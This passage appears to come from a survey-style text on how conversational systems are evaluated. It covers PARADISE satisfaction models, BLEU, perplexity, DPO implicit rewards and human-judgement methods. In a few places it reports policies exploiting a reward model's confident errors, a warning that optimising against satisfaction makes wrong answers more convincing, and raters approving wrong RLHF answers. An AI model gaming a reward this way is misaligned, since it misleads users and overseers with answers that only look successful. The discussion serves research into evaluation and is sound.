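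The reward model's mistakes were mostly failed calls that it scored as successes. Callers reported failure in 204 of the calls that it scored without asking them, and it classified only 52% of these as failures. The policy therefore received the full 20 points for nearly a hundred failed calls. The system was designed not to ask about these calls because the reward model had classified them as successes with high confidence. Asking only when the model is uncertain saves effort, but it leaves confident errors uncorrected, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

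Su and colleagues knew of research in which users ranked pairs of dialogues. They agreed that people are better at comparing than at giving absolute scores, but considered collecting these rankings too costly for real applications. RLHF later relied on such comparisons, though developers usually pay raters to make them.

### Satisfied with the wrong answer

How closely satisfaction follows success depends partly on what else a conversation offers. *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, 2011) applied the method to phone calls to a New York library for blind and disabled readers. The share of requested books that the librarian identified helped predict satisfaction in 50 calls, but not in the 26 held out as a test. The call with the lowest share, 62.5%, received the highest satisfaction score, 4.7 out of 5. Overlapping speech in parts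 of the call that weren't about finding books seemed to go with higher satisfaction, perhaps because it reflected rapport.

This is weak evidence that success doesn't matter. Librarians found every requested book in 78% of the calls, and all the satisfaction scores were between 3.8 and 4.7, so there was little variation to explain. Also, two annotators produced the scores by listening to recordings and guessing how the callers felt. But a caller can reasonably be pleased with a librarian who tried hard and failed, as long as the caller knows which books are missing.

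In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) had programmers use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to judge whether a medical records system met privacy and security requirements drawn from US law. The programmers did not know what was missing. For example, when a requirement concerned procedures for creating passwords, Copilot cited the code for resetting them, and the participant chose "Strongly Agree".

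That was typical. On a four-point scale, participants' average agreement with Copilot was 3.27 for its verdicts and 3.34 for the places in the code that it cited. The verdicts had an F1 score of only 0.381 out of 1 when compared with the consensus of two experts, and only about 15% of the cited places were correct. (The F1 score reported for the cited places, 0.203, is higher than both the precision and the recall it should be calculated from, so one of these figures must be wrong, but all three are low.) The participants were as easily convinced as the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments who approved wrong answers from models trained with RLHF.

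The researchers then fitted a PARADISE formula to 32 of the dialogues. Satisfaction fell with longer replies and with the number of turns in which Copilot supplied information, and rose when Copilot took the initiative. Task success was the last input removed from the formula (p = .134). With 21 candidate inputs and so few dialogues, its removal doesn't establish that correctness had no effect. Even so, Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn, "Do not optimize an agent against this function." They expect that doing so would make wrong answers more convincing. An agent could raise its score by writing shorter replies and volunteering more suggestions, even if it never cited a correct line of code.

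## What do BLEU and perplexity say about the quality of a reply?

PARADISE required a task to complete and users to survey. In the 2010s, researchers began training neural networks for open conversation, often with only large collections of recorded dialogue. They evaluated the results with BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, and perplexity, a score from language modelling.

### Counting shared phrases

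BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional one (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002). It compares the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, in the two translations. The precision pₙ is the share of the machine translation's n-grams that also occur in a professional reference translation.

Plain precision is easy to fool. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", the translation "the the the the the the the" has a precision of 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that each word counts only as often as it occurs in a single reference, and the precision drops to 2/7. Very short translations are another problem, because someone who writes only "of the" will usually match perfectly. A brevity penalty (BP) deals with these:

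BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ · ln pₙ), with BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise.

Here c is the length of the translation and r is the length of the reference. In the standard version, n runs from 1 to 4 and each weight wₙ is 1/4, so the second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions. BLEU-2 uses only single words and pairs of words. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero unless the software applies smoothing, which adds a small constant.

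Papineni's team tested BLEU on three translation programs and two human translators. Its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of ten English speakers and 0.96 with those of ten bilingual judges. Five data points are not many, especially when they range from a poor program to a native speaker. The team also warned that BLEU would often disagree with people about individual sentences, since they needed it to match human judgement only on average over a whole test set.

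### A night at the cinema

Good replies to a message can differ in meaning far more than good translations of a sentence can. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The system's reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies have nine words, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 9/9) = 1. But they share no words, so p₁ is 0/9 and BLEU is zero.

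Suppose another system answers, "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's see a movie." This makes no sense, but it matches 6 of 9 words, 5 of 8 pairs, 4 of 7 triples and 3 of 6 four-word phrases. Its BLEU score is the fourth root of 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or 0.59.

To find out how often such things matter, Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5. The replies were for 20 casual conversations from Twitter and 20 technical help sessions about Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Each conversation had five possible next replies: one written by a person, one picked at random from elsewhere in the data, and three from dialogue systems. Two of these systems retrieved an existing reply, one by matching keywords and the other with a neural network, while the third generated a new one. The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly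 with the rest.

They then compared the ratings with several automatic scores. METEOR is a word-overlap score that also counts synonyms as matches, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Three other scores used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning based on the words that tend to appear near it. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1.

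| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Word embeddings | 0.21 to 0.23 | −0.14 to 0.09 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic scores correlated significantly with the ratings on Ubuntu. On Twitter, BLEU-2 correlated best, but its correlation fell to 0.20 when punctuation and common words such as "the" were removed. BLEU-4 correlated almost as well, but only because of smoothing. Just four replies scored above a billionth, so nearly all of the ranking came from the tiny credit that smoothing gives for shorter matches.

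BLEU also depended more on a reply's length than human ratings did. Liu and colleagues split the Twitter replies into those within about six words of the reference's length and those that differed by more. Average BLEU-1 was 0.17 for the first group and 0.10 for the second, while the average human rating hardly changed (2.66 and 2.57). BLEU lowers a reply's score for being either longer or shorter than the reference, which is only what one person happened to write, so it doesn't simply favor long replies.

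The study had only 100 replies per source, too few for a correlation below about 0.2 to reach statistical significance, so BLEU may have had some weak relation to quality on Ubuntu. It also tested single replies, which Papineni's team had never said BLEU could judge, so the results leave open whether BLEU can rank whole dialogue systems over thousands of replies. The results are more damaging for training, because reinforcement learning uses scores for a policy's individual replies to determine which ones to encourage.

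Liu and colleagues found that the embedding scores could also mislead when used to compare whole systems. The scores separated newer systems from simple ones by statistically significant margins, so researchers who hadn't also collected human ratings might have trusted them. Liu and colleagues suggested training a metric on human ratings instead, and some of them soon built one called ADEM.

### Rating the references

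A year earlier, Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) had tried to fix BLEU in *deltaBLEU* by giving it more references, including bad ones. For each Twitter message in their test set, they searched 29 million exchanges for 15 replies to similar messages. Five crowd workers rated how well each reply fitted its new context, and the researchers converted the ratings to weights between −1 and +1. For instance, a remark about the weather in Russia received −0.7 as a reply to a message about someone's disappointed cousins.

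DeltaBLEU weights each match by the rating of the best-rated reference that contains it. Suppose a four-word reply is compared with two references, a good one with a weight of 0.8 and a bad one with a weight of −0.7. Two of the reply's words occur in the good reference, one occurs only in the bad one, and one occurs in neither. The matches add up to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.9. The maximum for four words is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so the precision is 0.9/3.2, or about 0.28. Ordinary BLEU treats both references as equally good, so its precision is 3/4, or 0.75.

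Galley and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of systems on blocks of 100 replies. The difference in deltaBLEU between two systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the difference in their human ratings. For ordinary BLEU, the correlation was 0.26 with one reference and 0.34 with only the well-rated references. Adding the poorly rated references lowered it to 0.32. Correlations tend to rise with block size, so the 0.48 is not comparable with Liu's 0.36 for single replies.

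The fix works, but people have to rate up to 16 references for every message in the test set. Those ratings can't be used to score replies to other messages, whereas a reward model can score replies to new prompts.

### Predicting the next word

Perplexity needs no raters at all. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given everything before it. For a text of m words,

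perplexity = exp(−(1/m) · Σ ln p(wᵢ)),

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a person's reply has four words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

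Perplexity is calculated on text written by people, so it doesn't take into account the replies the chatbot would write. A retrieval system that picks a stored reply without assigning probabilities to words has no perplexity. Liu's team left perplexity out of their study for this reason, and because it doesn't score individual replies. You can apply the formula to a single reply, but it then measures how predictable the reply is. A correct phone number is hard to predict, even though it may be the only useful part of an answer.

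Even so, one impressive result supports perplexity. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) at Google trained Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, on 40 billion words of social media conversation. They asked crowd workers whether each of its replies made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, while a remark about Roger Federer is both. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. The researchers included specificity because a bot that gave only stock answers did well on sensibleness alone.

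Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of Meena that differed in size, design and training time, and compared each version's perplexity with its SSA. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variance in SSA when workers chatted freely with the bot, and 94% on a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and an SSA of 72%, compared with 86% for people. They concluded that lowering perplexity further might be enough to bring a chatbot close to the human level.

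But these were all versions of one system, trained on the same data and using the same method to pick replies. When the researchers changed that method and filtered out replies that repeated earlier ones, SSA rose from 72% to 79%, half the distance to the human score. The model's perplexity did not change.

A model's most probable replies were also dull. When the researchers searched for the most probable answers to "Why do you like the ocean?", they got "Why don't you like the ocean?" and several variants of "I don't like the ocean, I love it." Answers that mentioned snorkelling or marine biology were much less probable. Meena therefore drew 20 replies at random and used the most probable, which is best-of-n sampling with probability as the score. This raised SSA by about ten points over a single draw. But the most probable of 400 replies made sense less often than the most probable of 20,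 which is a small case of over-optimisation.

So perplexity was a good guide to which version of Meena was better, but a poor one for comparing individual replies. SSA measures only part of what people want from an assistant. The fixed openings were mostly small talk, with no basic arithmetic or harder factual questions.

### The contest a nonsense reply could have topped

Automatic scores did less well on a more varied set of systems. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 contest in which 23 teams entered chatbots that had to adopt a short persona ("I like to ski", "I hate Mexican food") and get to know a stranger. The organisers chose the finalists by three automatic measures: perplexity, accuracy at picking the real next line out of 20, and word-overlap F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of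 the reply's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the reply). Crowd workers then held 100 short conversations with each finalist and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4.

| Finalist | Automatic rank | Perplexity | F1 (%) | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1 | 16.3 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| ADAPT Centre | 2 | 31.4 | 18.4 | 1.60 |
| Happy Minions | 3 | 29.0 | 16.0 | 1.92 |
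| Mohd Shadab Alam | 5 | 29.9 | 16.9 | 2.33 |
| Lost in Conversation | 6 | – | 17.8 | 3.11 |
| Little Baby | 7 | – | – | 2.44 |

Hugging Face led on all three automatic measures, but human judges preferred Lost in Conversation, and they ranked the team that came second on the automatic measures last. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that the six finalists left after the fourth-placed team withdrew are too few to estimate a correlation. They think the automatic measures were useful for weeding out weak entries, and would have found it very hard to choose finalists without them.

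The organisers reread a sample of conversations without knowing which bot was which, and they too preferred the winner. A common complaint about Hugging Face's bot was that it asked too many questions. It began a reply with a question word 107 times in its 100 conversations, compared with 12 times for people. People can tire of repeated questions even when each one is a good reply, but perplexity and F1 could not measure this because both score one reply at a time, following a conversation between two people.

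F1 had a worse defect. The organisers strung together some frequent words from the training data as "i am you to do and your is like". A bot that gave this reply to everything would have had an F1 of 19.6%, just above the best entry's 19.5%. In the cinema example, the nonsense gets an F1 of 22% just for sharing "I" and "do" with the reference, while the sensible reply about the Turing film gets zero. Since the contest ranked each team by its best placing on any of the three measures, the nonsense bot would have reached the final.

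### BLEU with better references

Despite results like these, word overlap has returned as a reward for language models. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU on almost 900 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. With five references written by strong language models, BLEU picked the reply that the user had preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer reply.

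Much of the difference came from the references. With a single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was above 72%, but with one from a very small model it was 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. The task had also changed, since requests to an assistant often have definite requirements, such as a fact or a format. In one example, a user asks for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, and the better reply shares the language labels and the figure 6.1 with the reference. BLEU did poorly in mathematics, where correct answers can take many forms. The 74.2% can't be compared directly with Liu's correlations, because choosing between two replies is a different test from predicting ratings.

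Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a reward. The policy wrote eight replies to each of 5,000 prompts, and the training algorithm made the replies with above-average scores more likely. For comparison, they trained other policies with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, with random rewards, or simply to imitate the reference replies. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four benchmarks, graded by a model judge.

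| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU came close to training with the reward model on two of the models and did slightly better on the third. Imitating the references did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about as well on Llama. Imitation trains the model to have lower perplexity on the references, so most of the benefit may come from good references, whichever score is used to learn from them.

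In a blind comparison of 120 cases, one co-author judged the BLEU-trained policy's replies at least as good as the reward-model policy's in 67.5% of cases, and a second did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second co-author preferred the reward-model policy's replies in nearly half of the cases. On an automatic test of factual accuracy, the BLEU-trained policy did better on two sets of questions and about the same on a third.

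The method still worked poorly with poor references. In a smaller experiment, references from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the average only from 34.3 to 34.6, although Gemini was one of the strongest models available. These references averaged about 670 tokens (words or parts of words), while the policy was limited to 512 during training, so the brevity penalty probably applied to most of its replies regardless of their content.

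BLEUBERI weakens the old verdict on BLEU without overturning it. BLEU's score for a reply to the friend who wants to see a film would still depend on whether any of the references said yes. Someone also has to supply a reference for every training prompt. About half of those in the main experiment came from models such as ChatGPT, which had already been through RLHF, so human preferences reached the new policy through the references. The training was also fairly light, with one pass through 5,000 prompts, and it is not clear how BLEU would hold up under heavier optimisation.

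### Probability as a reward

A model's word probabilities can also serve as a reward, provided they are compared with those of another model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the usual RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty. The policy that maximises it is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

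r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · ln Z(x).

Z is hard to compute, but it is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Developers can therefore put the log-probability ratio into that formula in place of a reward and train the policy directly on preference pairs. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), requires neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The ratio is called an implicit reward.

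In the earlier case, the starting model wrote A and B half the time each, and the best policy at β = 1 wrote A 73% of the time. The implicit rewards are ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 for A and ln(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 for B. They differ by 1.0, as do the original rewards of 1.2 and 0.2.

The ratio avoids perplexity's main weakness as a score for replies because it measures how far training on human choices has raised or lowered a reply's probability. A stock phrase may be very probable, but its implicit reward is zero if it is equally probable under both models. The two models can also score a reply from any source, including a retrieval system.

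In practice, the implicit reward seems to be somewhat less accurate than a separate reward model. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that the two fitted the training data about equally well, but the implicit reward was less accurate on five kinds of data unlike the training set, by 3% on average and 7% at most. This matters most to developers who use a DPO-trained model to label new preference pairs for another round of training, and Lin and colleagues recommend a separate reward model for that job. These results don't show that DPO produces worse chatbots than RLHF. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) treats that as a related but distinct question.

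## How should people be asked to judge a conversation?

Researchers who distrust BLEU and perplexity usually ask people to judge instead, but people's answers depend on how the researchers ask. Raters can give a score or pick the better of two. They can see one reply or a whole conversation, read a transcript or chat with the system themselves, and judge overall quality or look for particular faults. Developers who collect preference data for RLHF face the same choices, and they train the reward model on the judgements they get.

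### Scores out of four

*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) used the ConvAI2 contest's task and enjoyment scale to find out what makes people enjoy a chat. The researchers made 28 versions of one model by varying how much it repeated itself, how rare its words were, how closely its replies followed the user's last message, and how often it asked a question. More than 100 crowd workers chatted with each version for six turns, then rated their enjoyment and answered seven other questions.

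| Version (average scores, 1 to 4) | Enjoyable | Seemed human |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.35 | 1.81 |
| With less repetition | 2.89 | 2.50 |
| With less repetition and more questions | 3.07 | 2.42 |
| A person | 3.31 | 3.40 |

Repetition mattered most. Almost 47% of the word pairs in the starting model's replies had appeared in its earlier replies, compared with under 5% for people. The most enjoyable version also asked a question in 66% of its replies, more than twice the human rate. It matched the contest winner's enjoyment score, although the winner had been trained on about twelve times as much text. This version scored close to people on enjoyment but far below them on seeming human. A Loebner contest judge would therefore have rated it much lower than someone who just wanted a pleasant chat would have.

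Asking people directly about a flaw can miss a problem that shows up in their overall ratings. One version of a chatbot asked a question in nearly every reply, and only 12% of the workers said it asked too much. But they enjoyed it less (2.84) than the version that asked in 66% of replies. See and colleagues also warn that people may tolerate less questioning outside a task that tells them to get to know each other.

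The scale worked badly for interest. Three versions that used rarer words scored 2.90, 3.00 and 3.06, barely different from the 2.96 of the version they were built on. See and colleagues then showed other workers pairs of finished conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting. The same three versions won 56%, 76% and 84% of about 300 comparisons each. The workers' average kappa was 0.6, which means that two workers agree 80% of the time if both answers are equally common. See and colleagues suspect that people use the scale differently from one another, or that the first workers had rated how interesting the task was. However, the second test changed more than the question, since the new workers read the chats instead of taking part in them.

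### Two conversations side by side

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) turned this kind of comparison into a standard method. The rater reads two complete conversations, each between a chatbot and a person, ignores the person's lines and picks the better chatbot. Because the wording of a question can affect the answers, Li and colleagues tried 13 questions on about 20 raters each. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of raters gave the same answer. Agreement rose to 86.7% when they asked raters to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and pick the interesting one. For enjoyment they chose "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", which had 87.5% agreement. These figures are inflated because Li and colleagues had picked conversations in which a person should easily beat a weak, repetitive bot.

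With ACUTE-EVAL, researchers can reuse conversations from an earlier paper by having people compare them with a new chatbot's. This is useful because ratings from different studies are hard to compare. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) found that its ratings depended heavily on the day they were collected. The drawback of ACUTE-EVAL, as *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) points out, is that people have to hold the conversations and then compare them.

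Li and colleagues also argued that comparisons detect smaller differences than ratings do, but the evidence is mixed. Earlier papers had published enjoyment ratings for nine pairs of the chatbots (or people) in their study, and those ratings showed a statistically significant difference for five pairs. ACUTE-EVAL found significant differences for only three pairs when raters read conversations with people, but for all nine when they read self-chats, in which a bot plays both sides. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, found that ratings were more sensitive than comparisons for most of the eight qualities they tested. But they had only 32 comparisons for each pair of bots, so one bot had to win about 23 of them, or 72%, for the difference to be significant.

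### A single reply or the whole conversation

A bot can write good replies and still be hopeless to talk to. CEM, a chatbot designed to show empathy, had the best reported results on a test of single empathetic replies. Finch and colleagues asked students to chat with it, and the students rated it 1.1 out of 5 on average. In one chat, it gave a series of reassurances that might each have passed on their own. When the student mentioned getting ready for work, CEM wished them the best of luck, then said it was sure they would be fine and that it was so happy for them. When the student asked what it did for a living, it answered, "I am sure you will do great!"

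Occasional faults are also more likely to appear in a whole conversation than in a single reply. The four better chatbots in the main study ignored what the user had just said in about 10% of their replies. If such lapses occur at random, a conversation with 15 replies has a 79% chance of containing at least one, compared with about 10% for a single reply.

Smith and colleagues compared five ways of judging conversations, using versions of Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot. They expected the main version, with 2.7 billion parameters, to beat three others: one free to give shorter replies, one with 90 million parameters, and one not trained on dialogue datasets. The table shows how often the main version won when people were asked which bot they would rather talk to.

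| What people did | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Chose between two conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Chose between two self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rated every reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rated the conversation at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

No method was best for every comparison. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is most obvious when someone sees it mid-conversation next to a better reply. A difference in length stands out when two conversations appear side by side. Ratings worked slightly better for the comparison with the smaller model, which differed only a little in quality. The researchers also tried mixing turn-by-turn choices with choices between self-chats, but the mixture reached only 69% against the model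 without dialogue training.

These results come from only three pairs of models. The 93% also depends on leaving out the opening turn and counting each conversation as a win for the model that won more turns. The researchers chose this calculation because it separated the models best, and a simple average over all turns gives 80%. A higher win rate also doesn't always mean a more accurate judgement. If people overvalue long replies when they see short ones beside them, the method with the highest win rate in the first column may be the most biased.

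Comparisons also took a lot of paid work. Choosing between replies took 5.7 hours for each pair of models on each question, and choosing between conversations took 6.0. With three pairs and three questions, that is more than 50 hours for either method. Rating all four models on all three questions, both at every turn and at the end, took about 18 hours. However, the final ratings followed people's opinions of the later replies more closely than their opinions of the earlier ones.

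### Reading and taking part

Many researchers have tested chatbots on recorded conversations instead of live ones. They take the beginning of a recorded conversation, have each bot write the next line, and ask people which line is better. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) calls this static evaluation. In the paper's example, the recorded line is "you're weird" and the bot answers "i'm sorry", which seems reasonable. In a live chat, a user told the same bot that they were feeling sad. It said "no", then apologised twice and added that it didn't want to know. When the user called it weird, it apologised again.

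Static evaluation, in which readers judge a single reply to a human-written conversation, can misrank systems. The bot never has to continue from its own mistakes, and a reader who sees one reply can't tell that the bot gives everybody the same reply. A bot that relies on a few safe phrases may therefore score higher than one that is sometimes clumsy but can keep a conversation going, though the order may reverse when people talk to both.

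Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared static and live tests on six pairs of chatbots. One bot in each pair had extra training to recognise emotion and meaning. In the static test, six to eight workers judged each batch of 100 pairs of replies. They agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a median kappa of 0.18 for bots trained on film dialogue and 0.12 for bots trained on Reddit conversations. They called 27 to 39% of the comparisons a tie. In the live test, which produced 565 ratings, the extra training significantly improved the scores overall (p = .003).

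The static results leaned the same way, though, so this experiment shows that static evaluation is noisy and misses repetition, but not that it reversed a ranking. CEM comes closer to a reversal, because it led on single replies but the students rated it lowest of the six bots they tried.

Self-chat removes the human partner but keeps the bot's own mistakes in the conversation. In Li and colleagues' study, self-chat ranked six of seven chatbots in the same order as conversations with people did. The exception was the Hugging Face bot from ConvAI2, which dropped from fourth to last because its conversations with itself quickly broke down. Developers can still use self-chat for rough decisions. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) used it to choose between settings and saved human conversations for the final evaluation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted a formula that scored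 self-chats automatically, and its scores correlated with human ratings of the bots at above 0.7. They advised that a bot trained on this score should talk to a different bot or a fixed copy of itself, since otherwise it would write both sides of the conversation being scored.

### Looking for particular faults

An evaluator can ask whether each of a chatbot's replies contradicts an earlier one, instead of asking for a consistency rating from 1 to 5. Finch and colleagues built their method, ABC-Eval, from 16 such yes-or-no labels. Some describe faults, such as ignoring the user, repeating information or getting a fact wrong. Others describe neutral or desirable behaviour, such as changing the topic or using a fact correctly. The researchers collected 400 conversations of about 30 messages each between undergraduates and four chatbots, then paid experienced annotators to judge them with ABC-Eval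 and three older methods.

Even yes-or-no labels need careful preparation. In the first pilot, annotators handled up to nine labels at once, and their agreement was 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers split the work into tasks of one to four labels, agreement rose to 0.49. Part of that rise came from better-qualified annotators, but agreement among graduate students alone still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. For the main study, annotators had to pass a training session for each task. The researchers also tried workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, but too few passed the training to be useful.

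In the main study, two annotators agreed more often on most ABC-Eval labels than on ratings or comparisons. The labels also revealed more differences between chatbots. The rate of self-contradiction separated five of the six pairs of chatbots, while ratings of consistency separated two and comparisons separated one. But ratings of relevance did about as well as the matching labels.

| Method | Minutes per item | Estimated cost for the 400 conversations |
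|---|---|---|
| Rate the conversation on eight qualities | 2.8 | $374 |
| Compare two conversations on eight qualities | 4.4 per pair | $290 |
| Rate every reply on eight qualities | 19.9 | $2,658 |
| ABC-Eval, final choice of labels | 15.2 | $2,023 |

Finch and colleagues still recommend rating the whole conversation for overall quality, because this is cheap and reliable enough. But developers can't tell from such a rating what to fix, and it can hide serious problems. Lack of empathy, irrelevance, contradictions and lapses in common sense all helped predict how the students rated their conversations. Factual errors were a poor predictor, perhaps partly because students chatting for fun don't check facts, and because one of the bots made factual errors in less than 1% of its replies. Even so, fitting a model to such overall ratings would do little to teach it to value accuracy.

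### What RLHF raters see

RLHF data usually combines a comparison with a single reply and an overall judgement. The prompt may include earlier turns, but they are already fixed when the two replies are written, as in static evaluation. The rater usually isn't the person who needed the answer. This format makes preference pairs quick to collect and easy to fit with the Bradley-Terry formula, but it leaves out most of what the dialogue researchers learned from longer conversations. (Some developers now add rubrics, which list separate criteria much as ABC-Eval does.)

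Even careful raters will also disagree often. In the earlier example, 73% of raters preferred reply A to reply B, so two raters picked at random would make the same choice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). A reward model can learn from such a split, but the choices alone don't show whether raters had different tastes or some of them missed a mistake.

Rewarding each reply separately also discourages a model from asking questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. Reply A is a complete program that also makes everything lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. Reply B asks which method to use and how to handle errors. A model judge that scored each reply's helpfulness preferred A. But the conversation that began with A ended in a faulty program, even after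 the user corrected some of its assumptions. The conversation that began with B ended in a program that passed every test.

Wu and colleagues therefore score a reply by the conversations it leads to. For a reply m and a user's goal g, the multiturn-aware reward is

MR(m) = E[R(conversation so far, m, what follows | g)].

A language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times, and the reward is the average score of these continuations. Each score adds a measure of task completion to a model judge's rating of qualities such as engagement, then subtracts a penalty for length. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and the amount of computation.

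They trained a small Llama model this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. A model judge's rating of interactivity rose much more, but this is weaker evidence because the training reward included a similar rating.

A study with people by Wu and colleagues is more convincing. They had 201 paid workers write a document with the help of one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. Those who used the newly trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original and finished in 10.4% less time. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, which single-turn pairs could not have shown. One participant complained that the model had "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Each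 conversation cost $10 and took 28 minutes on average, so collecting RLHF data this way would be expensive.

The new model also asked unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90% for the original, though it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

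### Sixty snowballs, one fact at a time

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse language models perform when a request arrives in pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A model given all of this at once can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the multi-turn version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds one fact per turn. If the user mentions the melting last, the obvious answer on the turn before is 3 hours. A rater who saw only that earlier turn might well prefer "3 hours" to a question about whether anything slows Jay down.

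The researchers split 600 requests in this way, covering programming, databases, mathematics and other tasks. They ran each one ten times with 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations. On average, performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole request at once. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the text did not by itself cause the drop.

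Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's performance in its better runs fell by 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses and keep relying on them. For GPT-4o, average performance on four of the tasks dropped from 93% to 59%. Repeating all earlier information at every turn raised it only to 65%.

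These results fit Wu and colleagues' explanation but don't prove it, because Laban and colleagues did not compare models trained with different rewards. Their models also date from 2025 or earlier, but Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still have this gap. Chen and colleagues trained smaller models to answer a request that came in pieces as they would have answered it all at once, and the models recovered 92 to 100% of their single-turn performance. This suggests that the models already had the ability and lacked the right training. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise blame a breakdown in communication between user and model, not a lack of capability.

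### Language models as users

Both Wu's team and Laban's used GPT-4o-mini to play the user, which made thousands of conversations affordable. Laban and colleagues inspected several hundred conversations and found that their software had made errors in fewer than 5% of them. They thought real users would cause more trouble, since the simulated user always eventually supplied everything the model needed.

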